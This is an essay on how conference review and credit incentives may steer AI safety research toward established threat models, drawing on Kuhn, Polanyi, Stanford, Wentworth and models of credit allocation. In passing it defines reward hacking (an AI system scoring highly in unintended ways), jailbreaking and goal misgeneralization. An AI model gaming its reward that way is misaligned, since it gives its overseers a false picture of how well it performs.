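# How publication incentives favor refining established AI threat models

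## The claim, and how AI safety research gets published

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm and what might prevent it. Most of their work starts from a threat model, which is an account of what goes wrong, how, and under what conditions. A failure class is a kind of failure that covers many possible incidents. One example is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers never intended. Another is jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that a chatbot breaks its developer's rules.

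Both are established threat models, meaning that each has an accepted name, a body of papers and at least one standard test. Refinement is work that measures, attacks, defends against or explains an established threat model without proposing a new class of failure. Some refinement is expected in any science. Thomas Kuhn used the term "normal science" for research that solves puzzles inside a framework its community takes for granted. The stronger claim at issue is that publication incentives, meaning how conferences review papers and how universities, funders and employers credit them, push AI safety researchers to work on threats that already have a test rather than threats that nobody can test yet.

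### Two submissions

Two hypothetical papers reach the same conference reviewer in the same week. The first presents a new defence against jailbreaks and tests it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets readers compare results from different papers. Attacks succeed 12% of the time against the new defence and 20% of the time against the best earlier one. The second argues that if AI systems train and check their own successors, the whole line will stop catching one kind of error over dozens of generations, because each generation learns from the previous one's verdicts which errors carry no penalty. In this example, nobody has yet run such a chain for long enough to see the effect.

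The reviewer has plenty to do with the first paper. Did the authors run the earlier defences, the baselines, on the same underlying model? Did the attackers get as many attempts against each one? Is a gap of eight percentage points larger than the variation between training runs, which is the question of statistical significance? Does the code reproduce the result? These questions have answers, and at worst someone has to rerun an experiment to get them.

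A reviewer of the second paper can check whether the argument is coherent, whether its premises about training fit published results, and whether someone else made the argument first. But the reviewer has no earlier score to compare with and no run to repeat, and if the conclusion is false, may have no way of finding out.

The written criteria allow for work like the second paper. NeurIPS, one of the three big general machine learning conferences along with ICML and ICLR, asks reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance (meaning importance) and originality. Its 2026 guidelines count new "problem framings" as a form of originality, but they treat a fresh evaluation of existing methods as equally valuable. One of the questions under significance is whether a paper handles a difficult task better than previous work did, which the jailbreak defence paper can show with a number.

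ICML tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, so a high-impact idea has to meet the same technical bar as a modest one. The rule is sensible, and it favors researchers whose claims are easiest to check. On ICML's six-point scale, an "accept" requires good-to-excellent evaluation and reproducibility. ICML gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a weakness that keeps a paper at "weak accept", and lists "weak evaluation" among its grounds for rejection. Its decisions also consider reproducibility and whether code is available. A generous reviewer could read "evaluation" to include testing an argument against objections. We would need experiments to learn how reviewers actually treat unfamiliar work, because we can't tell from the review forms alone.

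### Three kinds of novelty

People who complain that reviewers dislike anything new often conflate three kinds of novelty. The first is a new method for a known problem, such as a better detector for reward hacking, and conferences publish this kind all the time. The second is a new label for a known problem. If a paper describes reward hacking but calls it "objective laundering", reviewers are right to mark it down.

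Goal misgeneralization was a new failure class. A system learns a goal that coincided with the right one during training, then pursues it in situations where the two lead to different behavior, even though the reward was correct throughout. One way to tell a new class from a new label is to ask whether the failure would remain if the known problem were solved. A flawless reward would eliminate reward hacking and "objective laundering", but not goal misgeneralization. Only this third kind of novelty matters for the claim about publication incentives.

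A reviewer can't always tell whether someone has found a new failure class or renamed an old one, because either paper will contain a definition, an argument and a few scenarios. The best way to separate them is a test on which the old failure and the new one give different results, but the author of an untestable threat model has no such test. Reviewers who reasonably suspect relabelling will therefore suspect some real discoveries too. There are grounds for the suspicion. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the field's distance from academia, reports that language-processing researchers complain about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes inside. They say the newcomers tend to "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues.

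### Main tracks

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work as conference papers, where other fields use journal articles. Authors submit by a fixed date, several reviewers score the paper, the authors reply, and an area chair weighs the reviews. NeurIPS set its 2026 main-track deadline at 6 May and its decisions for 24 September, twenty weeks later, and the NeurIPS (2026) meeting opens on 6 December. ICML takes about thirteen weeks from deadline to decision. Journals offer a route without deadlines, but far fewer papers take it. NeurIPS (2026) will present 88 papers that three journals accepted on a rolling schedule, whereas its main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

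ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and accepted 5,355. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. This scale matters to anyone with an unusual paper because a reviewer with four papers to read probably relies on whatever is quickest to check.

Organisers know that the standard form suits some good work badly. For 2026, NeurIPS had authors choose a contribution type, and reviewers interpret the criteria differently for each. One type, "Concept & Feasibility", is for highly novel ideas too large to validate in a single paper. It seems to suit the second submission, but reviewers hold such papers to a high bar on originality and significance, and the claims must still have strong support. NeurIPS contrasts them with workshop submissions, which need only partial support. NeurIPS (2026) offered two model papers for the type, one on capsule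 networks (a neural-network design) and one on a way of fitting statistical models to large datasets. Both papers include working experiments. Two examples don't establish a rule, but prospective authors will infer that experiments are expected.

The "Theory" type is better evidence that main tracks accept work without measurements. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments, and it welcomes new mathematical definitions of a phenomenon. The second submission could go there if it expressed its chain of successors as a formal model and proved that errors accumulate. It would still need to give readers a reason to think that real systems resemble the model. Many threat models are too imprecise for a proof.

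NeurIPS has a separate track for benchmarks, Evaluations & Datasets, which runs on the same timeline as the main track. Its scope includes new concepts if they come with a measure. The organisers gave the example of a 2011 paper whose main contribution was defining a new fairness metric. A paper proposing a new class of failure therefore clearly fits this track if it includes a metric, but otherwise has to be submitted elsewhere.

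### Position tracks and workshops

The most natural place for an argument is a position track, a separate route for papers that argue for a view. Such tracks are recent; ICML opened its own for the 2024 conference. *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) invited submissions with a compelling perspective that deserved more exposure. Reviewers now score these papers on support, significance, potential for discussion, clarity of argument and use of related work, none of which requires an experiment. ICML instructs reviewers not to comment on whether they agree with the paper.

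NeurIPS (2025) followed, accepting 40 of 496 position papers, about 8%, while its main track accepted 24.5%. The organisers had decided in advance on a small programme with more attention for each paper, so the gap doesn't show a distaste for argument. They also rejected some strong papers as too specialised or too technical for a broad discussion, and a detailed new threat model could easily be both. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) promised acceptance standards closer to those of the other tracks, a wider range of topics and more weight on how well authors argue.

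A position paper is also a slightly awkward format for a threat model. NeurIPS wants position papers to argue for what should be done, so the author has to turn "this could happen" into "researchers should study this". The organisers add that urgency doesn't excuse a weak argument, and that claims about machine-learning systems need a basis in technical research. They may also reject a paper that clearly belongs in another track, and authors can't switch tracks after submitting.

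Workshops are more relaxed than main conference tracks. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, and each workshop that takes papers runs its own call. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) welcomed work at any stage and promised decisions five weeks after its deadline. The workshop is non-archival, so its papers don't go into permanent proceedings and authors can usually submit them to a main track later.

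### Preprints, forums and company reports

Much AI safety work never goes through this process. Researchers post preprints, papers that no reviewer has yet approved, on the arXiv server, although arXiv has restricted position papers in computer science since late 2025. Laboratories publish reports on their own sites. Others write on LessWrong, a discussion forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

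The usual reason for not publishing at conferences is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world", and conferences take about three months at their fastest. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, they gave more mundane reasons. They already worked with the people they wanted to reach, they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, and they were busy and nobody wanted to do it.

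It is hard to say how much AI safety work skips peer review. Transformer's reporting includes interviews and reasons for skipping it, but no percentage. The nearest count is of papers that passed review. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, 2,874 of which matched only their safety keywords. So a good deal of safety work, broadly defined, does pass review. They excluded preprints, partly because preprints have not gone through review and partly to avoid counting papers twice, so their figures don't show what share of safety work skips review. A count like theirs could also miss a threat model that is well known on the Alignment Forum.

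Researchers who publish outside peer review still face gatekeepers. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer needs the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. At companies, the gatekeeper is the employer. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication and mostly commented on how a paper would look. He said this review shaped which projects people were willing to start. This is one man's account of one company, but it is relevant to the second submission because a paper about a new way for AI to fail is rarely good publicity for the company that builds the AI.

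### What each route is worth

Main-track papers are the credential on a doctoral student's CV that strangers can recognise. Conferences have only a few deadlines a year, so delays hurt a student's prospects. The organisers of the 2025 NeurIPS position track reported that around 35% of reviewers were unresponsive, and some researchers whose papers were rejected missed the deadline to try another conference. A workshop paper brings feedback and contacts but less prestige.

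Having a paper accepted can help an established academic even with people who never read it. *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, a report from the Taiwanese news outlet 聯合新聞網, describes an unusually explicit case. During a dispute with NeurIPS over the exclusion of sanctioned institutions, China's national science association announced that it would no longer accept 2026 NeurIPS papers directly as an applicant's representative work in its projects. Papers up to 2025 still qualify automatically. A forum post has no comparable status with such a funder, however good it is.

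Laboratory employees have the least need to publish at conferences. Adam Gleave of the safety organisation FAR.AI told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference starts, and that this weakens the incentive to submit at all. Laboratory employees also have a salary, an audience and often better access to models. The incentive to pass peer review should therefore be strongest for students and academics, and any effect it has on the choice of topics should appear first in their work.

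### Three claims and their rivals

The complaint about publication incentives contains three separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

1. **Concentration.** Published AI safety papers cluster on established threat models.
2. **Cause.** Publication incentives produce that clustering, or a good part of it.
3. **Harm.** The clustering leaves the field worse prepared than a wider spread of work would.

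Counts of papers by topic can support the first claim and leave the second untouched. The third could fail even if the first two hold, because the established threats might be the ones that most need the work. For the second claim there are at least four other explanations:

- The popular topics matter most.
- They are the most tractable.
- Funders or employers want them.
- Researchers lack the access to models that other topics would require.

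These explanations overlap with the incentive explanation, which makes them hard to test. A tractable problem also yields a paper before the deadline. But a researcher with a guaranteed salary and no interest in publishing would still have a reason to choose it.

Work published outside peer review offers a rough comparison. If reviewers were the whole cause, researchers who ignore them should spread out, but Transformer reports that the self-publishing part of the field has settled into a few small clusters of its own. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability on the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers, which closely matches the third rival explanation. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of the field, having put more than $205 million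 into work on transformative AI since January 2024. None of this is a measurement, but it does count against the simplest version of the second claim, in which conference reviewers alone determine what researchers work on. It leaves open a broader version in which researchers follow credit from any source, including a grantmaker's approval.

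## Kuhn, Polanyi and Stanford on why scientists keep to accepted problems

Scientists kept to accepted problems long before conferences scored papers, and philosophers of science disagree about whether this is a fault. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, held that a field needs a narrow focus to discover anything surprising. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, defended the standard his colleagues had used to reject one of his own theories. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, believes that modern research institutions have made scientists more cautious than their predecessors. All three had the natural sciences in mind, and their arguments apply only partly to AI safety.

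### Kuhn on puzzles

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that normal science is based on admired pieces of work, which he called paradigms. The chapter *The Route to Normal Science* defines a paradigm as an achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was one for eighteenth-century physicists. Readers soon used the word for any broad outlook, and Kuhn later used "exemplar" for the narrower idea that matters here, a solved problem from which newcomers learn what good problems and good solutions look like.

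Kuhn pointed out that physics students learn what "force" and "mass" mean mostly by working through exercises, and only a little from textbook definitions. As doctoral students they take on harder problems with fewer precedents, but they still model their solutions on earlier successes. By the end they can recognise sound work without being able to state the rules it follows. If Kuhn is right, reviewers can turn down an unfamiliar paper while sincerely believing that they have applied only the written criteria. Rewording a review form may therefore change less than its drafters hope.

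Kuhn called the problems of normal science puzzles because they resemble jigsaws. Anyone who buys a jigsaw can assume that the pieces fit together, so failure to finish it reflects on the player. If the box held random pieces from two different jigsaws, the picture might be impossible to complete, so it could not test the player's skill and would not be a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. A problem's importance does not determine whether it is a puzzle. Kuhn wrote that pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer or designing a lasting peace, often are not puzzles.

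Kuhn observed that when a project's result falls outside the expected range, colleagues usually blame the scientist and learn nothing about nature, which gives scientists a personal reason to stay with puzzles. They tend to dismiss problems that don't fit the paradigm as metaphysics, as another department's business or as too problematic to be worth the time. He thought a paradigm could even cut a community off from socially important problems that its members couldn't state with their shared concepts and instruments.

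The jailbreak defence in the earlier example is a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because the attacks and the scoring rule already exist and testing the defence is certain to produce a score. The paper about AI systems training their successors is more like the mixed jigsaw. The danger it describes may be real, but a capable researcher could study it for three years and still have nothing a reviewer can credit.

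Normal science also involves setting awkward results aside. For much of the eighteenth century, scientists could not derive the Moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some of them proposed altering the law of gravity at short distances. The rest kept the law and set the mismatch aside until 1750, when one scientist worked out how to apply it successfully. If they had given up the law at the first serious discrepancy, they would have lost a very good theory. But it is hard to know when to stop waiting, because, as Kuhn wrote elsewhere in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, no sharp line separates an unsolved puzzle from evidence against the theory.

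Kuhn thought this narrowness was worthwhile because scientists who share a paradigm can stop arguing about foundations, build special equipment for a few obscure measurements, and study part of nature "in a detail and depth that would otherwise be unimaginable". Early experimenters who weighed electrical attraction with ordinary pan balances found no consistent pattern. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb already believed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, so he built an apparatus to measure the force between point charges, and with it he found a pattern.

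Precise expectations also make surprises visible. A reading of 4.03 will surprise a researcher who expects 4.00, but not one who has no particular expectation. In "The Essential Tension", a 1959 lecture on scientific creativity, Kuhn concluded that a successful scientist has to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast. Scientists who know a tradition well enough to see exactly where it fails are the best placed to overturn it.

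Anyone who complains that AI safety researchers only refine known threats has to answer this argument. One possible answer is that the argument works only if the narrow work turns up the anomaly. Researchers who measure jailbreaks more and more finely will find surprises about jailbreaks, but they have no particular reason to run into an error that appears only after dozens of generations of successor systems. The argument also has a historical limit. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) notes that Kuhn assumed individual scientists working within isolated disciplines. AI safety researchers draw on several disciplines and do much of their work in teams.

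### Polanyi and the theory his colleagues rejected

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi asked how thousands of scientists coordinate their work with nobody in charge. He compared them to people assembling a large jigsaw in sight of each other, where each person watches the latest piece go in and looks for the next step it allows. Scientists can do this only if they broadly agree on which contributions to take seriously, and Polanyi described three standards they use to decide.

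Polanyi held that a scientific contribution must be plausible in light of current knowledge. It must also have scientific value, which he divided into accuracy, importance to the wider body of theory, and the intrinsic interest of the subject. He thought physics does well on the first two, while biology compensates with more interesting subject matter. His third standard was originality, which he measured by how much a result surprises other scientists. The requirements of plausibility and value push researchers to conform, while credit for originality encourages them to dissent, and Polanyi considered this tension essential.

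NeurIPS's criteria of quality, significance and originality correspond fairly well to Polanyi's, except that plausibility is not a separate criterion. A reviewer who finds a threat model far-fetched has to register that doubt under another criterion, most likely quality.

Polanyi illustrated plausibility with a case from 1947. Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing energies of up to a hundred electron volts to a metal wire. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi consulted could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the results or thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi thought they missed nothing by ignoring Rayleigh.

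Colleagues had once treated Polanyi's own theory of adsorption in much the same way. Adsorption is the collection of gas molecules on the surface of a solid, such as charcoal. In 1914 Polanyi, then in Hungary, proposed that the surface attracts molecules over some distance, so the gas grows denser towards the surface and condenses there in a thick layer. From the strength of the attraction at each distance, he could calculate how much gas a surface would hold at a given pressure.

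The American chemist Irving Langmuir had a rival theory, in which short-range forces hold a single layer of molecules. His theory fit the new electrical picture of the atom, which seemed to rule out the longer-range attraction that Polanyi's theory required. After moving to Germany, Polanyi defended his theory before leading experts including Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber, but did not persuade them. Around 1930, quantum mechanics explained a force of roughly the right kind, but chemists still neglected Polanyi's theory for years. The dispute was never clearly settled, and chemists now use both theories, for different materials and conditions.

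When Polanyi told the story in *Science* in 1963, he explicitly declined to argue for changing the balance between orthodoxy and dissent, in a passage that Nathan Jones reprints in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*. Bertrand Russell had written that science triumphed by replacing authority with observation and inference. In response, Polanyi wanted scientists to admit that they cannot do without the authority of current opinion, that this authority is a constant danger to progress, and that dissenters run grave risks.

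Polanyi kept the standard for a practical reason. Journals receive many submissions from cranks, frauds and bunglers, and referees who investigated every implausible claim would have no time for anything else, so they have to rely on what they already believe. By doing so, physicists were right about Rayleigh and wrong, or at least hasty, about adsorption, and they had no reliable way at the time to tell the two cases apart. Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion will sometimes suppress original work for a while, and wrote that "these risks have to be taken".

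Polanyi's defence is weaker for AI safety than for the physics of the 1920s. Einstein and Haber were comparing his theory with an account of matter supported by a great deal of evidence. A reviewer who finds a new kind of AI failure far-fetched usually has no theory that well supported to compare it with, and so relies more on what respectable papers have looked like before. Delay could also do more harm in AI safety. Chemists could neglect a theory of adsorption for decades without much harm to anyone, but a neglected account of how AI systems fail might be accepted only after they have failed that way. Still, Polanyi's practical problem largely remains, because conference reviewers are as overworked as his referees were, and a speculative threat model takes much less effort to write than to refute.

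### Stanford on a more cautious science

Kuhn and Polanyi both treated conservatism as a lasting feature of science. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) argues that science has become more conservative. He starts from what he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals to their theories, even when the evidence they had supported those rivals reasonably well. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably have such rivals too.

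Two other philosophers, Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith, had replied that scientific communities might search more thoroughly now, even if individual scientists are no more imaginative, because communities are bigger and information moves through them faster. Stanford answers that today's scientists are better than their predecessors at testing ideas but worse at coming up with fundamentally new ones, and he blames three changes in how science is organised.

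Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most scientists in Europe and the United States were amateurs with private means or a patron. They cared about their reputations, but they didn't need their colleagues' approval to make a living. Professional scientists did, although they could still work however they liked and be judged on their results afterwards. After the Second World War, governments began to fund academic research project by project, and panels of peers assessed each proposal in advance. The physicist Luis Alvarez, who built a large particle detector called the 72-inch bubble chamber, said that no group of peers would have approved it. The growth of "Big Science", with its large facilities and hierarchical laboratories, also left junior researchers carrying out the programme of a senior scientist who has to win the next grant for the whole laboratory.

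Stanford's argument depends largely on the move from ex post review, which judges finished work, to ex ante review, which judges a plan. It applies only indirectly to conferences, because they review finished papers. But a student who picks a project in the autumn and has to submit in May will try to guess what reviewers will accept, and so applies the reviewers' standards to the plan before any reviewer has seen it. The argument applies directly to grant applications in AI safety, which funders already assess ex ante.

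Part of Stanford's evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the median age at which a researcher with a PhD first led a grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 won over half of the competitive awards in 1980 and fewer than 17% in 2003. Since Kuhn thought that young scientists and newcomers were most likely to start revolutions, Stanford counts this as a loss of originality. These figures record who received grants, though, and are weak evidence of how novel the research was. Longer training or an ageing workforce could produce the same trend.

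Stanford also quotes many scientists who find the system too cautious. He concedes that people who lose competitions will complain about the rules, so he gives more weight to officials with no such grievance. Raynard Kington, as acting director of the NIH, said that its system probably discourages truly transformative research. This testimony is good evidence that insiders see a problem, but it doesn't show whether scientists produced more fundamentally new theories under the older arrangements, and Stanford doesn't count such theories. He would like more prizes and more grants to people instead of projects, though he expects these to fund a good deal of research that goes nowhere.

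### Replies to Stanford

In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2011), the philosopher Samuel Ruhmkorff argues that Stanford has given no evidence that the theories scientists accept today are likely to have plausible rivals that nobody has thought of. In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), he adds that we may eventually have evidence that no such rivals exist.

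The objection is more convincing for mature sciences than for AI safety. The field's list of failure classes is short and new, and researchers have added to it within their own careers, as they did with goal misgeneralization, which is a reason to expect more additions. However, Stanford's problem concerns ideas that nobody has had, whereas a researcher with an untestable threat model has had the idea but can't get credit for it. Publication incentives could suppress untestable threat models even if researchers had no trouble thinking of them.

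Another dispute concerns how much anybody should want radical alternatives. Scientific realists believe that our best theories are at least roughly true in important respects, so they expect few good rivals and might see little point in paying people to look for them. Stanford drew that inference on their behalf, and Dellsén disputes it in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*. Realists still have a reason to support the search, because a determined hunt for rivals that finds none strengthens the case for the existing theory. Similarly, an AI safety team that looked hard for new failure classes and kept finding old ones under new names would have learned something about how complete the existing list is.

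For publication incentives, the most important reply is Bedessem's (2019) *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research*. Much of the debate concerns peer review and funding pressures, but Bedessem argues that some conservatism comes from the nature of research itself. If so, scientists would keep to accepted problems even without peer review or limits on funding.

Kuhn's history of electricity supports this. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters. Sometime between 1740 and 1780, experimenters began to take Benjamin Franklin's theory for granted, moved on to more precise and specialised questions, and left the remaining holdouts behind. This happened without grant panels and before most scientists were professionals. Stanford suggests that Kuhn's normal science may describe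 postwar, grant-driven physics better than it describes science in general. Both could be partly right, since research may narrow on its own and then narrow further under review.

### Whether alignment has a paradigm

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Many alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic", which makes Kuhn's account difficult to apply. In that account, researchers without a paradigm split into rival schools. Each writer starts again from the foundations, nobody has to use a standard set of methods, and authors spend as much time answering other schools as studying nature. Kuhn would therefore expect work in such a field to scatter. If papers on AI safety cluster tightly, either the field has more of a paradigm than its members admit or something else is causing the clustering.

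The label "pre-paradigmatic" may not be very informative. Kiasari (2025), in *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?*, points out that all of computing is still pre-paradigmatic under a strict reading of Kuhn, who required a single dominant paradigm. Kiasari partly blames Kuhn, who dismissed counterexamples as rare or short-lived without explaining what would count as either. Deep learning researchers have long disagreed about whether to rely on scale or on assumptions built into the model, but this has plainly not stopped them from doing cumulative work.

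Kuhn's account allows paradigms to be local to a specialty. Physicists all learn the laws of quantum mechanics, he noted, but they learn them through different applications, so a change that overturns one specialty can leave neighbouring ones intact. AI safety researchers could likewise have shared exemplars for studying jailbreaks but none for working out what would make a superhuman system safe. They would then be doing normal science on the first topic while arguing about fundamentals on the second, which would explain why the field can look both crowded and unsettled.

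### Wentworth's postmortem

Alignment researcher John Wentworth had hoped that the field would acquire a paradigm and speed up. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a forum post from December 2024, he called that hope "basically dead". He thought some of a paradigm had formed, but around the wrong problems. In his view, most safety researchers were "streetlighting", like the drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

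He explains this mainly by selection and illustrates it with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't rely on their own observations. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge between them. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for AI governance. Bob has some toy results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding. When this happens across hundreds of newcomers, the field fills up with people like Bob, although nobody decided that Alice's problem was unimportant.

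Wentworth adds that many people never get as far as Alice. They notice a hard problem, see no way to begin, and switch to something easier before they have really thought about it. He also describes a lab head who hears two experts disagree about how dangerous AI is and adopts the view that lets the company keep racing.

None of these stories mentions a journal or conference. Bob's rewards are grants and a sense of progress, so *The Field of AI Alignment* supports the broader incentive claim, about credit from any source. It provides no independent evidence of concentration, because Wentworth assumes that easy problems dominate and refers doubters to other posts. He also grants that the selection model doesn't rule out the easy problems being the right ones.

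Polanyi would probably have approved of Alice's decision. He advised scientists to choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for them, because a problem beyond their abilities wastes those abilities entirely. Wentworth responds that somebody has to make progress on the hard problems, and that the field has recruited the wrong people to do it. He blames student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, for bringing in fairly typical science undergraduates. He says the work needs roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, and that physicists tend to see ways to make progress that others don't. His example is the attendees of ILIAD, an alignment theory conference. But these people chose to attend, so they may be unusual among physicists too.

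One case in Kuhn's history of electricity is more awkward for Wentworth. Some early electricians thought of electricity as a fluid and concentrated on how it flows through conductors. They were studying what their theory handled well, since it could not really explain attraction and repulsion. Yet the idea of bottling the fluid led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, and Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to win acceptance for his theory. An observer in 1740 would have had trouble telling whether these men were streetlighting or getting traction. A wrong guess was less dangerous for them, though, than it may be for people preparing for powerful AI.

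Part of Wentworth's explanation is also hard to falsify. Researchers often defend easier work by saying that it makes useful marginal progress, or that it will help with near-term AI systems which can then tackle the harder problems. He classes both defences as rationalisations and predicts that anyone argued out of one will find another. Many may, but the plan to use near-term systems is good or bad regardless of why somebody adopted it, and asking researchers for their reasons can't test a theory that discounts every reason they give. The selection model is easier to check, because someone could follow a cohort from one training programme and record who started on which problem, who switched, and who received a second grant. Wentworth illustrates the model with invented characters instead of data of this kind.

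### Standards on loan from machine learning

AI safety could also behave like normal science without having its own paradigm. Kuhn noted that interpreting a young science's facts requires some prior beliefs about theory and method. If the facts don't already imply those beliefs, researchers bring them in from outside, perhaps from another science. For AI safety, the obvious source is machine learning. Researchers trained in it learned that a good paper takes a known task, beats a baseline and reports the margin, often on a shared benchmark, and they apply that standard to research on threats.

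The encyclopedia entry *Thomas Kuhn* describes a paradigm as supplying both puzzles and the tools for solving them. On the borrowing account, AI safety gets its tools from machine learning but its worries from elsewhere, including philosophical argument and forum posts, and researchers end up working on the worries that fit the tools.

This weakens Kuhn's defence of a narrow focus. In his example, someone who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light has to show, using the accepted theory of optics, that its readings are the wavelengths in the theory. Otherwise colleagues may decide that he has measured nothing. There is no comparable theory for jailbreak success rates. A success rate is a good measure of how often certain attacks worked on a certain system, but machine learning's standards don't require an author to show what it implies about harm or about a more capable system.

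A bare count also gives researchers few of the precise expectations that help specialists notice an anomaly. AI safety may therefore be neglecting whatever doesn't fit, as normal science does, while benefiting less from its narrow focus than physics did. It still benefits somewhat, because people who spend years attacking chatbots come to know them well enough to be surprised even without a theory.

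If habits from machine learning explain the clustering, researchers trained in that field should keep to testable threats even where nobody cares about conference papers, and physicists and philosophers should study a wider range of threats even when they need publications. If credit explains it, career stage and employer should matter more than training. Transformer's report that self-publishing researchers have settled into a few clusters of their own fits the training explanation somewhat better, as does Wentworth's impression of the physicists, but both observations are anecdotal. The two explanations will also be hard to separate in any real career, since students learn which problems are respectable at the same time as they learn which ones get papers accepted.

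## Models of problem choice when credit comes from publication

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of how scientists choose problems when they want credit. These models can help identify which features of a reward system would make AI safety researchers cluster on the same problems, though they can't establish that these researchers behave as modeled. In the oldest of these models, the desire for a prize leads researchers to spread out across different problems.

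### Kitcher's prize

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, which everyone considers more promising, or guess and build models. If every chemist sensibly picks crystallography and it fails, the whole community fails, so the community would do better to have some chemists build models.

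Kitcher then supposed that the chemists want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist's chance is therefore the probability that their method works divided by the number of people using it. In an invented example, 90 chemists choose between crystallography, which has a 60% chance of working, and model-building, which has a 30% chance, and even one person can realise nearly all of a method's potential. If everyone uses crystallography, each chemist has a 0.67% chance of the prize, and the first to switch to model-building has almost 30%. Others follow until 60 chemists use crystallography and 30 build models. Each then has a 1% chance, and nobody gains by switching.

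In general, the number of researchers on the better method settles near p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), where N is the total number of researchers and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the better and worse methods will work with ample staff. The philosopher Michael Strevens built on this to defend the priority rule, under which the first discoverer takes the prestige and runners-up get little. In *Novelty vs. Replicability*, Romero (2017) objects that this defence assumes findings will replicate. Michael Weisberg reports, on a research page also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon got qualitatively different behavior when they slightly weakened two key assumptions in the Kitcher and Strevens models.

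Kitcher himself identified a problem with methods that respond slowly to the first few people who try them. Suppose the chemists are the same, but each method needs 18 people to reach its full potential. On the S-shaped curve Kitcher used, a chemist who switches methods alone has a 0.27% chance of the prize, compared with 0.67% for staying, so everyone stays. Three who switched together would each have a 0.74% chance. Kitcher concluded that a little autocracy might help, because a lab director who changes direction takes the graduate students along.

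Research on a new class of AI safety failure probably also starts slowly, because whoever proposes it has no shared test or colleagues' code to use. A lab head could move several people onto the problem at once, but a doctoral student can't.

Two of Kitcher's assumptions fit AI safety badly, and both make his result look too optimistic here. He assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer, which isn't true of a threat nobody can test. He also had the chemists compete for a single prize, so crowding on one approach pushes some of them to try another. Researchers working on jailbreak defences don't have to split one prize, because a large conference can accept many papers on one threat in the same year, and each earns its authors credit.

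### Credit out of proportion to importance

In *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, Kleinberg and Oren (2011) model researchers who choose among projects that differ in importance and difficulty. The natural rule gives each project credit in proportion to its importance and divides that credit equally among those who succeed. Under this rule, self-interested researchers generally don't distribute themselves across projects in the way that is best overall.

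Suppose two researchers each choose between an easy problem worth 3 units, which anyone who tries will solve, and a hard one worth 10 units, which a researcher has a 10% chance of solving. If both choose the easy problem, they split the credit and get 1.5 units each. Switching to the hard one would bring an expected 1 unit, so neither switches, and the community gets 3 units of value. If one did switch, the expected total would be 4 units. To get one of them to switch, the community has to offer more than 15 units of credit for solving the hard problem, which is worth 10.

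*The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), a later paper on dividing credit between coauthors, summarizes Kleinberg and Oren's main result as showing that communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to get them solved. Kleinberg and Oren also found that giving some researchers more credit than their contributions deserve can raise collective output. So an AI safety topic that attracts more credit than its importance warrants is not, by itself, evidence of a badly designed system, because the excess may be needed to get the work done.

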